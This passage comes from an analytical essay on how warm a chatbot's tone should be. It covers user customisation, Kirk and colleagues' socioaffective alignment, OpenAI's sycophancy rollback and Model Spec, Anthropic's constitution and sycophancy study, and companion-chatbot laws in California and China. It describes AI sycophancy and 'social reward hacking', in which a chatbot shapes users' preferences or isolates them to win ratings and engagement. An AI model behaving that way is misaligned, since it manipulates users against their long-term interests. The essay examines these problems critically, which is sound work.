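A cold tone can also affect users. In the four-week trial, some people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest model. The premise that warmth creates unearned trust is also doubtful for mild forms of warmth, because greetings, praise and emoji did not clearly raise trust in the flood-barrier experiment. The case for restraint is therefore stronger for a chatbot that claims to miss its users than for one that only greets them.

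### The user's choice

Developers can let users set the tone themselves instead of choosing one for everyone. Tastes differ, and adults can decide how they want to be addressed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called customisation "the real solution" in an August 2025 post quoted by BGR. A visible setting might also make people less likely to mistake warmth for goodwill, since anyone who has turned it up knows the warmth comes from the setting.

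But using a warm chatbot may create a preference for it. Suppose Ines, before she starts, would rate a neutral chatbot 6 out of 10 and a warm one 5. After a month with the warm one, she rates it 8 and the neutral one 4. A developer who asks her only at the end will conclude that warmth suits her, but she slightly preferred the neutral chatbot at first and might have grown used to it if she had spent the month with it instead.

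Something like this happened in the four-week trial. Using a friendly model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, and people who used a distant one came to find it more engaging.

A preference that comes from experience can still be a good one. Ines may have learned that she works better with encouragement, or she may merely have come to need the chatbot, and it is hard to tell which. It would help to ask her again after two weeks without it, and after telling her that warmth training made some models less accurate. If she still wants the warm version, her preference deserves considerable weight.

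How much weight to give Ines's preference also depends on what the setting changes. She knows best whether emoji annoy her, but she is a poor judge of how many wrong answers she has accepted, because she would have rejected any she noticed.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat this as a general problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals. Developers usually specify or demonstrate the goals, then use feedback such as ratings to check whether the system meets them. This works best if the goals are stable and come from outside the interaction. In a long relationship, the system can get better ratings by influencing what users want and how they judge its replies.

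Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that serve its short-term objective, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. They compare it to a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A chatbot could similarly discourage a user from seeing friends and then comfort the user about being alone. Training that rewards longer conversations could produce this behavior even if nobody intends it.

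Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with human goals while taking account of this mutual influence. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, each connected to a basic psychological need:

| Need | Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Competence | Should the AI satisfy what users want now, or challenge them for their later benefit? |
| Autonomy | How can users' choices remain their own when the AI helps to shape their preferences? |
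| Relatedness | How should AI companionship be balanced against relationships with people? |

If the proposal were applied to tone, developers would judge a chatbot by how its users fare over months rather than by how they rate single replies. Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real users in natural settings, and for tools that help people notice patterns in their relationship with a chatbot that they would not endorse on reflection.

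The proposal doesn't determine how warm a chatbot should be. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate change of preference is hard to distinguish from undue influence, and we would need to make that distinction in Ines's case. Their tools would also have a drawback, because to detect an unhealthy attachment, a company would have to monitor very private conversations and decide which attachments count as unhealthy.

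### OpenAI's changes of course

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how users' preferences can mislead a developer. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Expert testers were uneasy, but OpenAI went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a launch over problems of personality or reliability, even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up on a single reply, but long use can also shape satisfaction.

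When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users missed GPT-4o's warmer tone and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. Others had used the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners, as Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI soon let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o, and about a week later it made GPT-5 warmer.

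These complaints don't show whether the warmth had been good for people, because users would protest at losing GPT-4o whether they had benefited from it or become dependent on it. People also had grievances besides tone. The change had disrupted their work, and Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that a fault in the system that chooses between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of a day.

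By November 2025, OpenAI had told Axios that it could train and test warmth and sycophancy independently, so a friendlier model need not be more sycophantic. OpenAI released the menu for adjusting ChatGPT's warmth in December. Independent training may well be possible, but the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth did become more sycophantic, so a developer has to test for sycophancy each time it trains a model to be warmer.

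### What the published guidelines require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. The rules on tone, agreement and dependence have different levels.

| Subject | Intended behaviour | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendly, like a colleague and not a close personal friend | Users and developers, even indirectly through their own style |
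| Flattery and agreement | No empty praise, and no change of position just to please the user | Users and developers, but only with an explicit instruction |
| Dependence | No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones | Nobody |

This lets users choose the tone within limits. Someone who opens with "yooooooooo" can get a casual reply without asking for one, but a casual style is not supposed to make the model agree more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't drift with the mood of a conversation, and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. The weak point is that the people who most want agreement can still ask for it.

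The examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguish being kind from claiming to have feelings. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may respond warmly but may not claim a special connection in return. It should ask questions because the answers would help, not merely to keep the conversation going. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the product, but acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

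Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. The last condition covers users whose current wishes and long-term interests differ, but Claude has to judge what those interests are. Judgement can adapt to unforeseen cases, but outsiders will find it harder to check than compliance with rules.

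In a 2026 study of people seeking guidance from Claude about their lives, Anthropic sorted 37,657 conversations by topic. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to the passage Willison quotes. A chatbot discussing these two subjects usually hears only one side or can't check a claim, so the low average is a poor guide to how it treats someone describing a quarrel with a partner.

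### A grieving user with a medical question

Suppose Leila tells a chatbot that her mother died of bowel cancer last month. She adds, "I've had bleeding when I go to the toilet for a week, but that's just stress, isn't it?" Stress is a poor explanation. Most bleeding like this has a minor cause, such as piles, but she should see a doctor soon and mention her mother's illness.

A supporter of warmth would say that a kind reply may keep Leila talking long enough to mention another symptom. A supporter of restraint would worry that sympathy easily turns into false reassurance, and has some evidence, since the warmth-trained models lost the most accuracy, on average, when users were both sad and mistaken. Leila's own choice of tone doesn't help much to settle the question, because she may have picked the warm setting months ago while looking for recipes, without medical advice in mind.

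The chatbot could reply, "I'm so sorry about your mum. Stress is unlikely to explain a week of bleeding, though, so please book a doctor's appointment and mention her cancer. It often turns out to be something minor." The *Model Spec* calls for this kind of answer. The model may empathise with why someone holds a belief, but the facts should not depend on how the person phrases the question. The *Model Spec* also rules out even white lies. Warmth is therefore welcome if the medical content stays the same. Developers can test this by deleting the sympathetic sentences from a warm reply and comparing the rest with a neutral reply.

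### A lonely user who returns every night

Tomas, who lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening, is a harder case. The *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user feels lonely "tonight". In the approved reply, the chatbot expresses sympathy, offers to talk and asks what would help. In the rejected one, it says it wishes it could hold the user and claims that their conversations make it happy. But Tomas could receive the approved reply 40 nights in a row, and the habit might be bad for him even if each reply is acceptable on its own.

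Warmth would comfort him each time, though probably not for long. A colder chatbot might prompt him to call a friend, but if he has none, it might leave him with nobody to talk to. He would probably choose warmth, but after 40 nights that choice may partly reflect habit.

Socioaffective alignment means considering the rest of Tomas's life. If the conversations give him the confidence to go to parties, they are probably helping, but if he has stopped phoning his sister, they may be harming him even though he enjoys them. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could kindly ask about her and encourage him to call, without claiming to have missed him. This kind of warmth seems safer for Tomas, although the four-week trial did not test kindness and claimed feelings separately.

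The chatbot is also unlikely to end the conversation itself. OpenAI instructs its models not to do so before the user does, which is usually polite but sets no limit for someone who doesn't want to stop. Any limit has to come from elsewhere in the product, such as ChatGPT's break reminders during long sessions.

### The law in California and China

The California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mainly governs disclosure and safety. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, the law may cover a general-purpose chatbot as well as apps sold as companions.

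Operators must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

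The law doesn't regulate friendly wording, and it does little about dependence in adults. Operators must give break reminders every three hours only to users they know are minors. An earlier draft, summarised in a California Assembly committee's analysis from July 2025, would have required operators to remind all users every three hours that the chatbot was not human. Under the final law, a companion app can tell an adult "I missed you" every night if it meets the other requirements. Telling users that the chatbot is an AI may weaken the effect of such a line, but in the experiments on labels, people still grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Annual reports to the state, due from July 2027, will count crisis referrals but won't measure dependence.

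China's rules address emotional interaction more directly. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction, as Xinhua reported in *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The final version does not cover customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*.

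The Measures bar services from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional reactions. China's Deep Synthesis Regulation, in force since January 2023, already required a conspicuous disclosure label on dialogue services that imitate a person and could mislead the public.

Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains that dependence is one of the risks behind China's new rules. Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules also contain a design requirement, which in the December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to induce dependence or replace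 social contact. Such a rule is hard to enforce from transcripts alone, because "I'm here if you'd like to talk" may be either ordinary kindness or part of a scheme to keep users online.
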